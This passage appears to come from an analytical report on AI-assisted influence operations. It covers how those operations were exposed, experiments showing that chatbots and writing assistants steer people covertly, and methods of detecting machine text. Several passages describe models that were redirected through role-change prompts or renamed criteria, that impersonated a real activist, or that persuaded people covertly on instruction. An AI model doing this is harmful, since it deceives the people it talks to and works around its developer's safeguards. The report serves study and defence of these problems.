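Meta's investigators also caught the Burke Institute, by a different route, and removed 24 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. Some belonged to what Meta calls "full-stack synthetic personas", imaginary people with AI-generated photographs, videos, biographies and research articles. Meta says it found all the networks in its August report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and links between accounts, and maintains that this kind of detection still works against campaigns that use AI.

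The Israel-based commenting network had an obvious structure of this kind. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists in countries including France, Togo, Iran and Australia. Clusters of cruder automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts, so that the platforms' ranking systems would show the posts to more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and thinks the network worked for several clients. The network's targets included the New York mayoral race, which ended in November 2025, and the French municipal elections of 2026, so it had probably been active for some months. Its follower count is hard to interpret because the "child" accounts existed to make the main accounts look popular.

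Other operators gave themselves away. The users of three Iranian accounts in Anthropic's report had foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. They then told Claude their locations, employers and jobs. Some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer. The person behind the Bangladeshi pipeline rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection while running a program called "fake_news_3.py". Each run produced 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 instructions for generating images, all supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. One internal message included the words "no one knows the news is fake".

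PRISONBREAK was a network of more than 50 X accounts that posed as Iranians and urged people to overthrow their government. During the war of June 2025, it made the mistake of posting a fake, AI-generated video of an Israeli strike on Evin Prison in Tehran while the real strike was reportedly still under way. Citizen Lab argued that someone must have prepared the video with advance knowledge of the strike. It concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under close supervision, was most likely responsible, although it had no direct proof.

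Some of these mistakes are harder to avoid than they look. A campaign has to explain its aims to its staff and software, and anyone who explains them to a chatbot leaves a record with the chatbot's developer.

### Tips, leaks and an admission

Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group. The tip led to a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, who was using Claude to produce material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station Wagner set up in 2017. The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and told Claude to avoid formatting that would make the text look machine-written. Most of the results looked like the work of a local journalist.

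Claude did much of the station's office work as well. It wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored staff articles against political criteria, and recommended whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically weighted, the operator gave the criteria more neutral names and continued. But Claude refused to label real people as militants, a label that could have led the security forces to act against them.

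Anthropic linked the operator to an organisation called Politology, which took over some of Wagner's influence work. OpenAI found signs that the same organisation was behind Dark Clark. The two developers may therefore have seen parts of the same enterprise on different continents, and neither could have found both parts from its own logs.

Companies also tip each other off. OpenAI told Anthropic about a Kenyan user who had returned to its platform after a ban, and Anthropic found the same activity on Claude. The user was generating political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them sound spontaneous. Some praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same template, word for word, was also used to produce promotional posts for shops.

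Leaked company files can reveal a firm's methods and customers, but they do not establish how many people saw its campaigns. The GoLaxy documents, which researchers at Vanderbilt University analysed, describe a company that grew out of a state-affiliated research institute. Defense One reported that GoLaxy had run influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, using a system called GoPro to spread material on social media. The documents also pointed to work with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, although nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls the firm.

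Outside investigators can also follow an operator from one campaign to the next. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced a network of fake accounts to an Israeli influence operation that claimed to have gone out of business. The network promoted the chip company Nvidia and opposed American export controls. Whether or not AI wrote the posts, the case illustrates how an operator can persist. The rarest route to exposure is an admission by the people responsible, as when university researchers told the moderators of a Reddit forum that they had been testing AI-written arguments on its members.

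### A disputed case

An operation's purpose can remain unclear even after it is exposed. Frenkel and colleagues reported that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose founders used to work for the spyware company NSO Group, had run AI agents that commented on Israel's coming election. An American security official said the agents had created thousands of accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

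The Jerusalem Post quotes a different account from the company's co-founder, Maor Sellek: "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns." He said the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, was "for defensive research and testing", to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection. He also said that the firm had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked.

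Posting on both sides could have been a neutral test or an attempt to inflame an argument, as the Internet Research Agency did with its opposing rallies in Houston. I do not think the public evidence is enough to tell which. It made little difference to the Israelis who argued with the accounts, because they had not agreed to take part in either.

### Whether anyone noticed an effect on opinion

Investigators found these campaigns through accounts, documents, timing and tips. In the terms used earlier, they started from behavioural traces and sometimes content traces. Nobody appears to have found any of the campaigns from an effect trace, such as a change in public opinion, and investigators asked about influence only afterwards, if at all.

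Dark Clark came closest to being discovered through its effect on the public. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, according to the operatives' internal reports, one false story drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted. Even so, people had noticed particular false claims, not a shift in public beliefs about Ukraine that led them to look for a cause.

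Operators sometimes tried to measure public opinion themselves. Meta removed a network that a Russian public relations firm ran with ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state. The network promoted favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, to Americans, and distributed surveys asking whether they viewed him positively. In Moldova it used a fictitious research institute to run polls with leading questions, then advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. If files from such a group leaked, they might contain before-and-after opinion figures that no outsider has. Those figures would need to be treated with caution, because an organisation that skews polls for the public might also exaggerate its results to its superiors.

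Other operators measured things that were easier to produce. The Malaysian platform, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, held census data and millions of voter records covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official. But users could choose how many artificial views each target received, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic could not verify the dashboard's numbers, and the client could learn nothing about voters from views that the software had manufactured.

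DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. The exposed cases do not answer that question because almost nobody collected the evidence that could.

### Time to exposure before and after language models

Secondary Infektion, an older Russian campaign, gives some sense of how long an operation could stay hidden without AI. Researchers first described it in June 2019, after it had been running for more than five years. They worked from a small set of accounts that Facebook had removed the month before. In a 2020 report, Graphika traced the campaign to January 2014. Its operators had posted more than 2,500 items in seven languages on over 300 platforms, including forged letters from politicians. They typically opened an account,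 posted once and abandoned it, which left little activity to connect one account with the next.

The AI campaigns with usable dates lasted about four to 15 months before a company or researcher exposed or disrupted them, but those dates are approximate. For example, the operators of the Burke Institute registered its website in February 2025, OpenAI's sample of its articles begins in September, and Fortune found no archived content from before October. Depending on the starting point, the institute operated for about 18, 11 or ten months before OpenAI exposed it in August 2026.

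The known cases do not show that AI has made campaigns easier to catch, because only those discovered quickly can be in the record so far. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so an operation that began using it on the first day and stayed hidden for as long as Secondary Infektion would not come to light until 2028. Secondary Infektion also stayed hidden for an unusually long time. Investigators exposed Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitated news websites, within months of its start in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

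AI developers can now find some campaigns before anyone else does. This could shorten the average time to exposure for operators who use Claude or ChatGPT without changing it for others.

Campaigns often continue after they are exposed. Meta says that disruption displaces threats but rarely eliminates them. Doppelganger was still active in 2026, four years after Meta publicly blamed a Russian firm called the Social Design Agency for it. The operation stopped for more than a month early that year, resumed by targeting Hungary before its election, and then went back to targeting France and Germany. Several smaller campaigns have also split off from it.

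Secondary Infektion achieved very little in its five years of secrecy, and hardly anyone engaged with its posts. The notable exception came in 2019, when it circulated leaked documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States. The documents were genuine, and they became important when the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn, who had a large audience, held them up at a press conference during the general election campaign.

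### How little most campaigns achieved

The AI cases follow a similar pattern. Anthropic gave Breakout Scale ratings to eight of its nine operations: one in Category One, three each in Categories Two and Three, and one in Category Four. It found that most of the material drew "little or no authentic engagement". An operation can receive a Category Three rating without evidence of wide reach. The Bangladeshi pipeline received one because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts' own audiences.

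According to Meta, the Burke Institute network spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements and ended up with about 200 followers on each platform. That is at least $16 per follower, even if all of them were real people. Meta also says its systems usually block Doppelganger's advertisements before anybody sees them. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout for a China-linked campaign about American data centres. In November 2025, Graphika used the phrase "AI slop", which fits most of these cases too.

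A sceptic can therefore argue that language models do little for propagandists, who already had enough text but too few people who wanted to read it. On this view, 70 fake newspapers without readers are not much better than one. I find this persuasive for most of the fake-account networks in these reports.

This argument is less persuasive for operations that already had an audience. Radio Lengo Songo already had listeners in Bangui, so it did not need to attract followers. Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users worked on material for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT. One user produced captions and voiceover scripts for television, at least some of which aired. Another told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified and to present the claims as confirmed. Anthropic found that state media, including radio and global television, gave operations their widest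 genuine reach.

The operators of Bogus Bylines, an Iranian campaign, posed as seven invented journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to independent publications, using ChatGPT to improve their drafts and pitches. About a dozen outlets published the articles, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated social media comments in bulk, but almost nobody responded to them. NPR reports that, across the campaigns OpenAI examined, the company found that stories in established media seemed to spread further than posts from fake accounts.

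In these successful cases, AI mainly helped a small staff write more, in better English or Spanish, and keep their paperwork in order. OpenAI said that both of its October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". That may be reassuring about autonomous swarms, but investigators who look only for swarms could miss a well-written article attributed to an invented journalist.

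Low engagement is also weaker evidence of failure when a company has interrupted the campaign. Anthropic says it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience, so their reach reflects when it found them more than what they could have achieved. The French agency's news sites might have stayed unread for years, or they might have slowly climbed the search rankings, as the operators designed the articles to do.

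### Campaigns outside the developers' view

These cases have the bias discussed earlier, since they include only campaigns that investigators caught. The developers' reports also leave out operators who use only privately run models. As the researcher Kyle Chan points out in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, no company can shut those models down.

Refusing a request does not necessarily stop a campaign. In one of the Chinese cases in OpenAI's February report, the company's model refused to help plan an operation, which apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back to have a status report edited. A more disciplined operator would have written the report without help, and OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

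Investigators found the agent-run campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described even though the campaigns used open-weight models. Using a private model hides the writing of a campaign but leaves its public activity exposed. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary residents of large American cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments, which made them highly visible. The agents also had to open accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, where the platforms could watch how those accounts behaved.

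Private conversations lack even that protection. In another of Anthropic's cases, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn the activist's style. They then told Claude in Persian that it was now that person. Claude held live political conversations with the activist's contacts through a copy of the activist's account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were dealing with an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages and built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

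Anthropic rated this operation Category Two, which fits its public posts reasonably well but reflects very little of the conversations. Anthropic discovered the impersonation because the operators used Claude. If they had used a private model, the evidence would have been Telegram messages between people who thought they knew each other.

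## Experiments on whether people notice being steered

Experimenters know whom they tried to influence and in which direction, and they can ask those people afterwards what they noticed. Investigators of real campaigns usually start late and seldom interview anyone who read the posts, so they learn little about whether readers were suspicious at the time. In the main experiments with AI, most people did not report noticing anything. But the experiments differ a lot in how much the AI influenced people and how well the researchers measured noticing.

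### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider.

The researchers' draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the treatment, which they assigned to posts at random. In the generic version, language models saw only the post. In the personalised version, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The "community aligned" version used a model that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies and another model chose the best.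 A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded posts that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478. Personalised replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic replies 17 percent and community-aligned replies 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human replies. The margins of error for personalised and generic replies overlap almost completely, so the experiment gives no real evidence that profiling people helped.

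According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The forum's moderators found out in March 2025 because the researchers told them, as planned. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April.

That silence is weaker evidence than it looks. The moderators' announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), explained how users could discuss the fake accounts without breaking the forum's Rule 3. If users had to worry about that rule even after the disclosure, some may have kept earlier suspicions to themselves. A user could also have thought a comment sounded like ChatGPT and moved on, leaving the researchers no record of the suspicion.

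A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, report that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though they note some confusion about the order of events. The list that the researchers gave the moderators included accounts that Reddit had already removed for breaking its terms. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had not known about the experiment, so its systems had apparently caught many of the accounts without anyone there realising that a university was behind them.

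### How much the Reddit comments persuaded anyone

The 18 percent figure is also uncertain because the analysis excluded more than half of the posts, which had been deleted, and people who delete a post may differ from those who leave it up. If the three versions were about equally common, the AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the people who deleted their posts would have awarded one, the rate across all 1,061 posts would have been about 7 percent, more than twice the human rate. However, it is unclear from the draft whether the human baseline also excluded deleted posts.

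The human baseline is also easy to beat. It pools direct replies from the whole community, including hasty one-sentence replies, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts. The researchers partly answered this objection by comparing the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised version did better than 99 percent of them, and better than 98 percent of a smaller group with a long record of earning deltas. The researchers also say in the draft that replying quickly does not explain the AI's advantage.

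A delta records that someone publicly conceded a point in a forum where doing so is customary. It does not show that the change was large or that the person still held the new view a week later. Everyone who posts there has also asked for counterarguments, unlike most people a campaign would want to reach. Alpert and Adams add that the study did not control for bots and trolls, and that the AI may sometimes have been persuading other AI accounts.

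Nobody is likely to settle these questions with the original data, because the researchers decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the dataset.

### The ethical objections

The accounts used invented identities that suited the argument. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given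 informed consent.

The CMV Mod Team also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the committee approved to personalised ones without seeking new approval. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people on the forum might stop arguing in good faith if they suspect they are talking to bots.

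The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. The university at first defended the project's insights and called its risks minimal. It is hard to call the risks minimal when the AI posed as an abuse counsellor and could easily have been replying to someone who had been abused. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed to it. That is a good alternative for measuring persuasion, but people who have agreed to rate arguments know they are in a study, so they can't show whether an unsuspecting user would have noticed.

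### What the AI comments had in common

Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the total posted as 1,783. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the tactics in each archived comment.

In 43 percent of the comments, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a past trauma. In 46 percent, it referred to the identity of the person it was addressing or of another group. About 65 percent of the comments appealed to first-hand experience, which the software did not have, and 75 percent cited outside sources such as studies or laws. Nearly all the comments disagreed with the poster about something, but 73 percent also conceded a point or expressed partial agreement.

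Jaidka and Ahmed compared these rates with earlier research on human arguments from the same forum. Most human counterarguments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. The AI comments therefore had a recognisable style as a group. A user who read just one would have seen a well-informed stranger with a relevant story, which is common on the forum. Only someone who could compare hundreds of the comments, and already knew which accounts to collect them from, would see the pattern.

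The researchers also found cues linked to common errors of judgement. For example, 44 percent of the comments used a vivid case as if it showed how common something was. Two people checked a sample of 400 of the model's labels and agreed with about 95 percent of them. The researchers had already used that sample to improve the labelling instructions, so they treat the figure as an upper bound. The paper's summary highlights confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but it ranked only fifth in the paper's counts, at 24 percent.

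None of this shows which tactics worked, because the archive does not record which version of the experiment produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare AI and human replies within the same threads. Their results do make the ethical objections more serious, because invented identities were routine in the comments rather than confined to a few cases.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

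Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured noticing much better in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly assigned sponsored status to a random fifth of the books each person saw, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

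Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In the mildest chatbot version, sponsored books also came first, but the descriptions were neutral. In the second, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third added a warning beforehand and labeled those books "Sponsored". In the fourth, the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

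| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy of those who reported bias | Overall detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
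| Persuasion with concealment | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Putting sponsored books first, either on the search page or in the chat, made little difference to how often people picked them. Telling the model to persuade people made a very large difference, and the five models did not differ significantly from one another.

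The last column shows how accurately participants identified the sponsored books. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who named three books and was right about two scored 67 percent. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The overall figure is the average across all participants.

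Detection accuracy is therefore not the share of people who noticed the chatbot's bias. A participant who correctly named one sponsored book but missed several others still scored 100 percent. The overall scores are low mainly because few people reported any bias. Most of those who reported bias in a persuasive chatbot could correctly identify sponsored books.

On the search page, by contrast, the people who reported bias did little better than guessing. About 11 or 12 percent of participants seem ready to call a shopping tool biased even when it hardly steers them. The rate of reported bias in the concealed version, 14.6 percent, is not statistically distinguishable from that background rate. Some of the people who reported it had noticed something real, because they named the right books 68 percent of the time, but an outsider who only counted complaints would have struggled to tell the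 secretly persuasive chatbot from the search page.

### Labels and the meaning of "noticing"

In the version with labels, the researchers told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and every promoted book carried a label. Still, 60 percent said afterwards that they had perceived no bias or promotional steering.

It seems unlikely that so many people missed the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen them without connecting them to the way the chatbot argued. People may also not think of openly labelled promotion as bias. In that case the question misses some people who noticed the promotion, and it may do so in the other versions too. Some participants who talked to an unlabelled persuasive chatbot may have thought it favoured certain books, as a bookseller might, and still have answered no.

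Labels and warnings also did little to protect people. The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Labels may still help, since the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a small increase. But even a 15-point reduction would leave the labelled chatbot far more effective than the search page. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions in February 2026, about two weeks after the others, which slightly weakens the comparison.

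People can evidently be aware of persuasion without resisting it. A shopper who reads a label learns that a company paid for a recommendation, but still doesn't get a fair description of the other books. This matters for advertising in chatbots, where labels are the obvious remedy.

### The cost of concealment

Concealment made the chatbot's persuasion harder to detect but also less effective. Compared with the search page, open persuasion led about 39 more people in every hundred to choose a sponsored book, while concealed persuasion led about 18 more.

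Differences in the model's tactics and style during the conversations account for more than 90 percent of the gap in influence between the two versions. When the model did not have to hide its aim, its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than those of other books. It also tied the sponsored books to the reader's tastes and gave the alternatives flat descriptions or added caveats about them. When told to be subtle, it did less of all this, and its sponsored descriptions were only 29 words longer.

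The tactics most closely associated with success made other books look worse. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about the alternatives or described them without enthusiasm. Outright false claims were rare. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so other features of the conversations might explain part of the association. A shopper is unlikely to notice that a chatbot has undersold a book they have never heard of.

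The trade-off supports the point, from the discussion of hidden campaigns, that hiding usually reduces an operator's influence. This is only partly reassuring, because the concealed chatbot still got people to choose sponsored books nearly twice as often as the search page did, and the operator only had to add an instruction.

The participants may not have cared much about their choice. After the task, they could keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, because people valued the books it had pushed as much as those they had found for themselves. However, the books cost $7.40 on average, and most participants preferred a dollar. Steering someone's choice between two novels they would trade for a dollar is probably much easier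 than changing their mind about something that matters to them.

When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion versions and by about one point on the search page. So some people objected to the steering once they knew about it, but most who had kept their book still chose to keep it.

### Writing assistants with opinions

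People may have less reason to be on guard against software that offers to finish their sentences than against shops, which they know want to sell them things. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad.

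The assistant changed both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. Participants who used it were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the side it favoured, although on average they wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves. In the survey, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which most researchers would call small.

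People were less likely to notice the slant when they shared it. When the assistant took their side, 10 percent disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30 percent when it opposed them. Even when it opposed them, more than half called it balanced. These groups are approximate, because the researchers asked about people's original opinions only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced some of the answers. Still, the difference suggests that campaigns that strengthen existing opinions will attract fewer complaints than those that try to reverse them.

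Most participants also thought that the assistant had not affected their argument. Only 34 percent of those who agreed with it, and about 20 percent of those who disagreed, said that it had inspired or changed their thinking. Individual answers are hard to check because nobody can know what a particular person would have written without help, so the average shift is better evidence of the assistant's influence.

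Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) tested the idea again in two experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The topics were more political and included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports an average shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale.

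The new experiments also help explain the effect. Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted no suggestions. The effect therefore can't come only from people accepting biased sentences and then inferring their own opinions from what they had written, which Jakesch and colleagues had suggested as a possible explanation. Reading the assistant's arguments can't fully explain it either, because the suggestions had a stronger effect than the same kind of material shown as ordinary text. Seeing an argument while deciding what to say may give it extra weight, but this is a guess.

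Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tested warnings. They told some people before the task, and others afterwards, that the assistant might be biased. Neither warning reduced the shift. Together with the results for labelled books, this is fairly strong evidence that a general warning is poor protection. Someone warned that an assistant is biased still has to work out which suggestions are slanted, and by how much, while writing.

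These experiments are among the closest to covert political steering by a chatbot, along with the Google DeepMind study, described earlier, of a chatbot with a covert goal. Users may find it harder to protect themselves against the writing assistants, because the user is doing the writing and has no obvious persuader to resist.

### Recognising machine-written text

Jaidka and Ahmed summarise earlier research as showing that people consistently struggle to tell AI text from human text and often find the AI credible. That would make it hard for people to protect themselves from fake accounts by learning to recognise AI writing. The Reddit experiment is consistent with this, although, as noted above, its users may have had suspicions they did not voice.

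Practice is the obvious way to get better at spotting AI texts. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025) asked participants to identify AI texts and gave only one group feedback on their answers. It found no consistent relationship between people's attitudes to AI and their success. However, in the group without feedback, people who believed that AI writes grammatically correct text did better than those who did not. The AI texts were largely correct, so mistakes were a poor clue. The researchers warn against reading much into single results like this one, but people plausibly learn what AI writing looks like from the examples they have caught, and newer models may write differently.

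Recognising AI-written text helps only when a campaign hides its use of AI. Even people who could do this perfectly would not have learned from it which books the shopping chatbot was promoting, or which opinions the writing assistants were.

### Months of exposure

A real campaign can last for months, but these experiments measured one brief encounter. The median participant in the book study finished in about 11 minutes. The writing task in the 2023 study took about six minutes, and the attitude survey followed in the same session. The Reddit experiment ran for four months but, as far as the archive shows, did not expose anyone to persuasion for that long. Its 1,532 comments were spread across 1,515 threads, so nearly every thread received only one.

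Small effects could add up if a person used the same slanted assistant every day. They could also fade by the next morning, or stop growing once the person had heard all the arguments. Researchers can't tell which of these happens from a single session. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use might build trust and so strengthen the influence, or it might make people more sceptical.

Whether people would notice bias over repeated use is just as hard to predict. If someone used the openly persuasive shopping chatbot ten times, with an independent 22.3 percent chance of reporting bias each time, they would have a 92 percent chance of reporting it at least once. But if the same observant people noticed every time and everyone else never did, the figure would stay at 22 percent. The true figure is probably in between. If the occasions were independent, false suspicion would also be common.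 At the search page's rate of 11.7 percent, 71 percent of users would report bias at least once in ten sessions, mostly without being able to say which products the page had favoured.

A user who notices manipulation on a public forum can warn thousands of others. If a fifth of readers had seen through the Reddit accounts and said so, the experiment would probably have ended within days. A chatbot's users talk to it separately, so a fifth of them could become suspicious and still have no way of finding out that the others agreed.

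Paid participants may also behave differently from ordinary users, but it isn't clear in which direction. The Zurich researchers criticised earlier studies because people who are paid and know they are being observed may not respond naturally. Participants who want to finish quickly may accept whatever a chatbot offers. In the 2023 writing study, people who spent the least time on their posts followed the assistant most closely, although it also influenced those who took four to six minutes. But Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and such people ought to be more suspicious than the average shopper.

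The experiments also remove much of what competes with a campaign in ordinary life. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online. Someone deciding how to vote or whether to oppose an incinerator has months to read other sources and talk to friends, and usually starts with a firmer opinion than most people have about an unfamiliar novel. These differences could make steering much weaker in ordinary life than in the experiments. Any remaining influence could also be harder to notice, because nobody routinely asks people outside an experiment whether their software seemed biased.

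Researchers could run a longer experiment by giving several thousand volunteers a writing assistant for six months, slanting it for a random half of them, and surveying everyone again some weeks after switching it off. The volunteers would have to agree in advance that the study might deceive them, and that alone might make them more watchful than the people a real campaign would reach. Skipping this step would make the study more realistic, but it would mean experimenting on people without their consent, as the Zurich researchers did.

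## Detecting machine-written content

People are poor at recognising AI text, so platforms and researchers mostly rely on software. Some programs analyse a text's style, and others check for a mark or record added by an AI developer. The best detectors are now very accurate on long texts, but influence operations often post short comments. Many honest people also write with AI, so detecting AI text doesn't prove manipulation.

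### Judging a text by its style

To train a classifier, developers collect texts that people wrote, usually before ChatGPT existed, and texts that language models produced. They then adjust a neural network until its scores separate the two groups. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way.

A likelihood-based detector runs the text through a language model and records how probable the model found each word, given the words before it. Language models tend to pick probable words, while people are less predictable. The usual summary is perplexity, which for a text of *n* words is

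perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(word | earlier words)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Low perplexity suggests a machine, but people also write predictable sentences, and an odd request can make a machine write surprising ones. Binoculars, a popular free method, therefore compares the text's perplexity with how surprising one model's predictions are to another model. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text with other versions that a model might have written, because machine-written text tends to be unusually probable compared with its alternatives.

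Both kinds of detector produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged), but it also lets more AI text through.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer builds into the model's choice of words. In a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured words, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a favoured one. The division changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing strange, but anyone who knows the rule can recreate the divisions and count the favoured words.

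Suppose that half the vocabulary is favoured at each step. An unmarked text should then contain about 50 percent favoured words. If a text of *n* words contains *g* favoured ones, the test is

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4),

which measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce. A 200-word post with 130 favoured words has a *z* of about 4.2. Chance would produce a count that high in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked posts. In a 20-word comment, the same proportion is 13 favoured words, and about 13 percent of unmarked comments would have at least that many. The watermark is equally strong in both texts, but the comment is too short for the test.

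Rewriting weakens the evidence. If someone rewrites the 200-word post so that half its words no longer follow the pattern, it will contain about 115 favoured words. Roughly one unmarked post in 50 would reach that number by chance.

*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) points out that a watermark also depends on the developer's cooperation. The consultancy in the incinerator example runs an open-weight model on its own computers. It controls the software that chooses the words and has no reason to add a watermark.

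### Signed records for images and video

Cameras and image generators can attach a signed record of where a file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. The device or program computes a digital fingerprint of the file, adds a statement of what made the file, then signs both with a private cryptographic key. A platform can later recompute the fingerprint and check the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the picture or the statement, the check fails. Editing software can add its own signed entries, so the record can also show how the file was changed.

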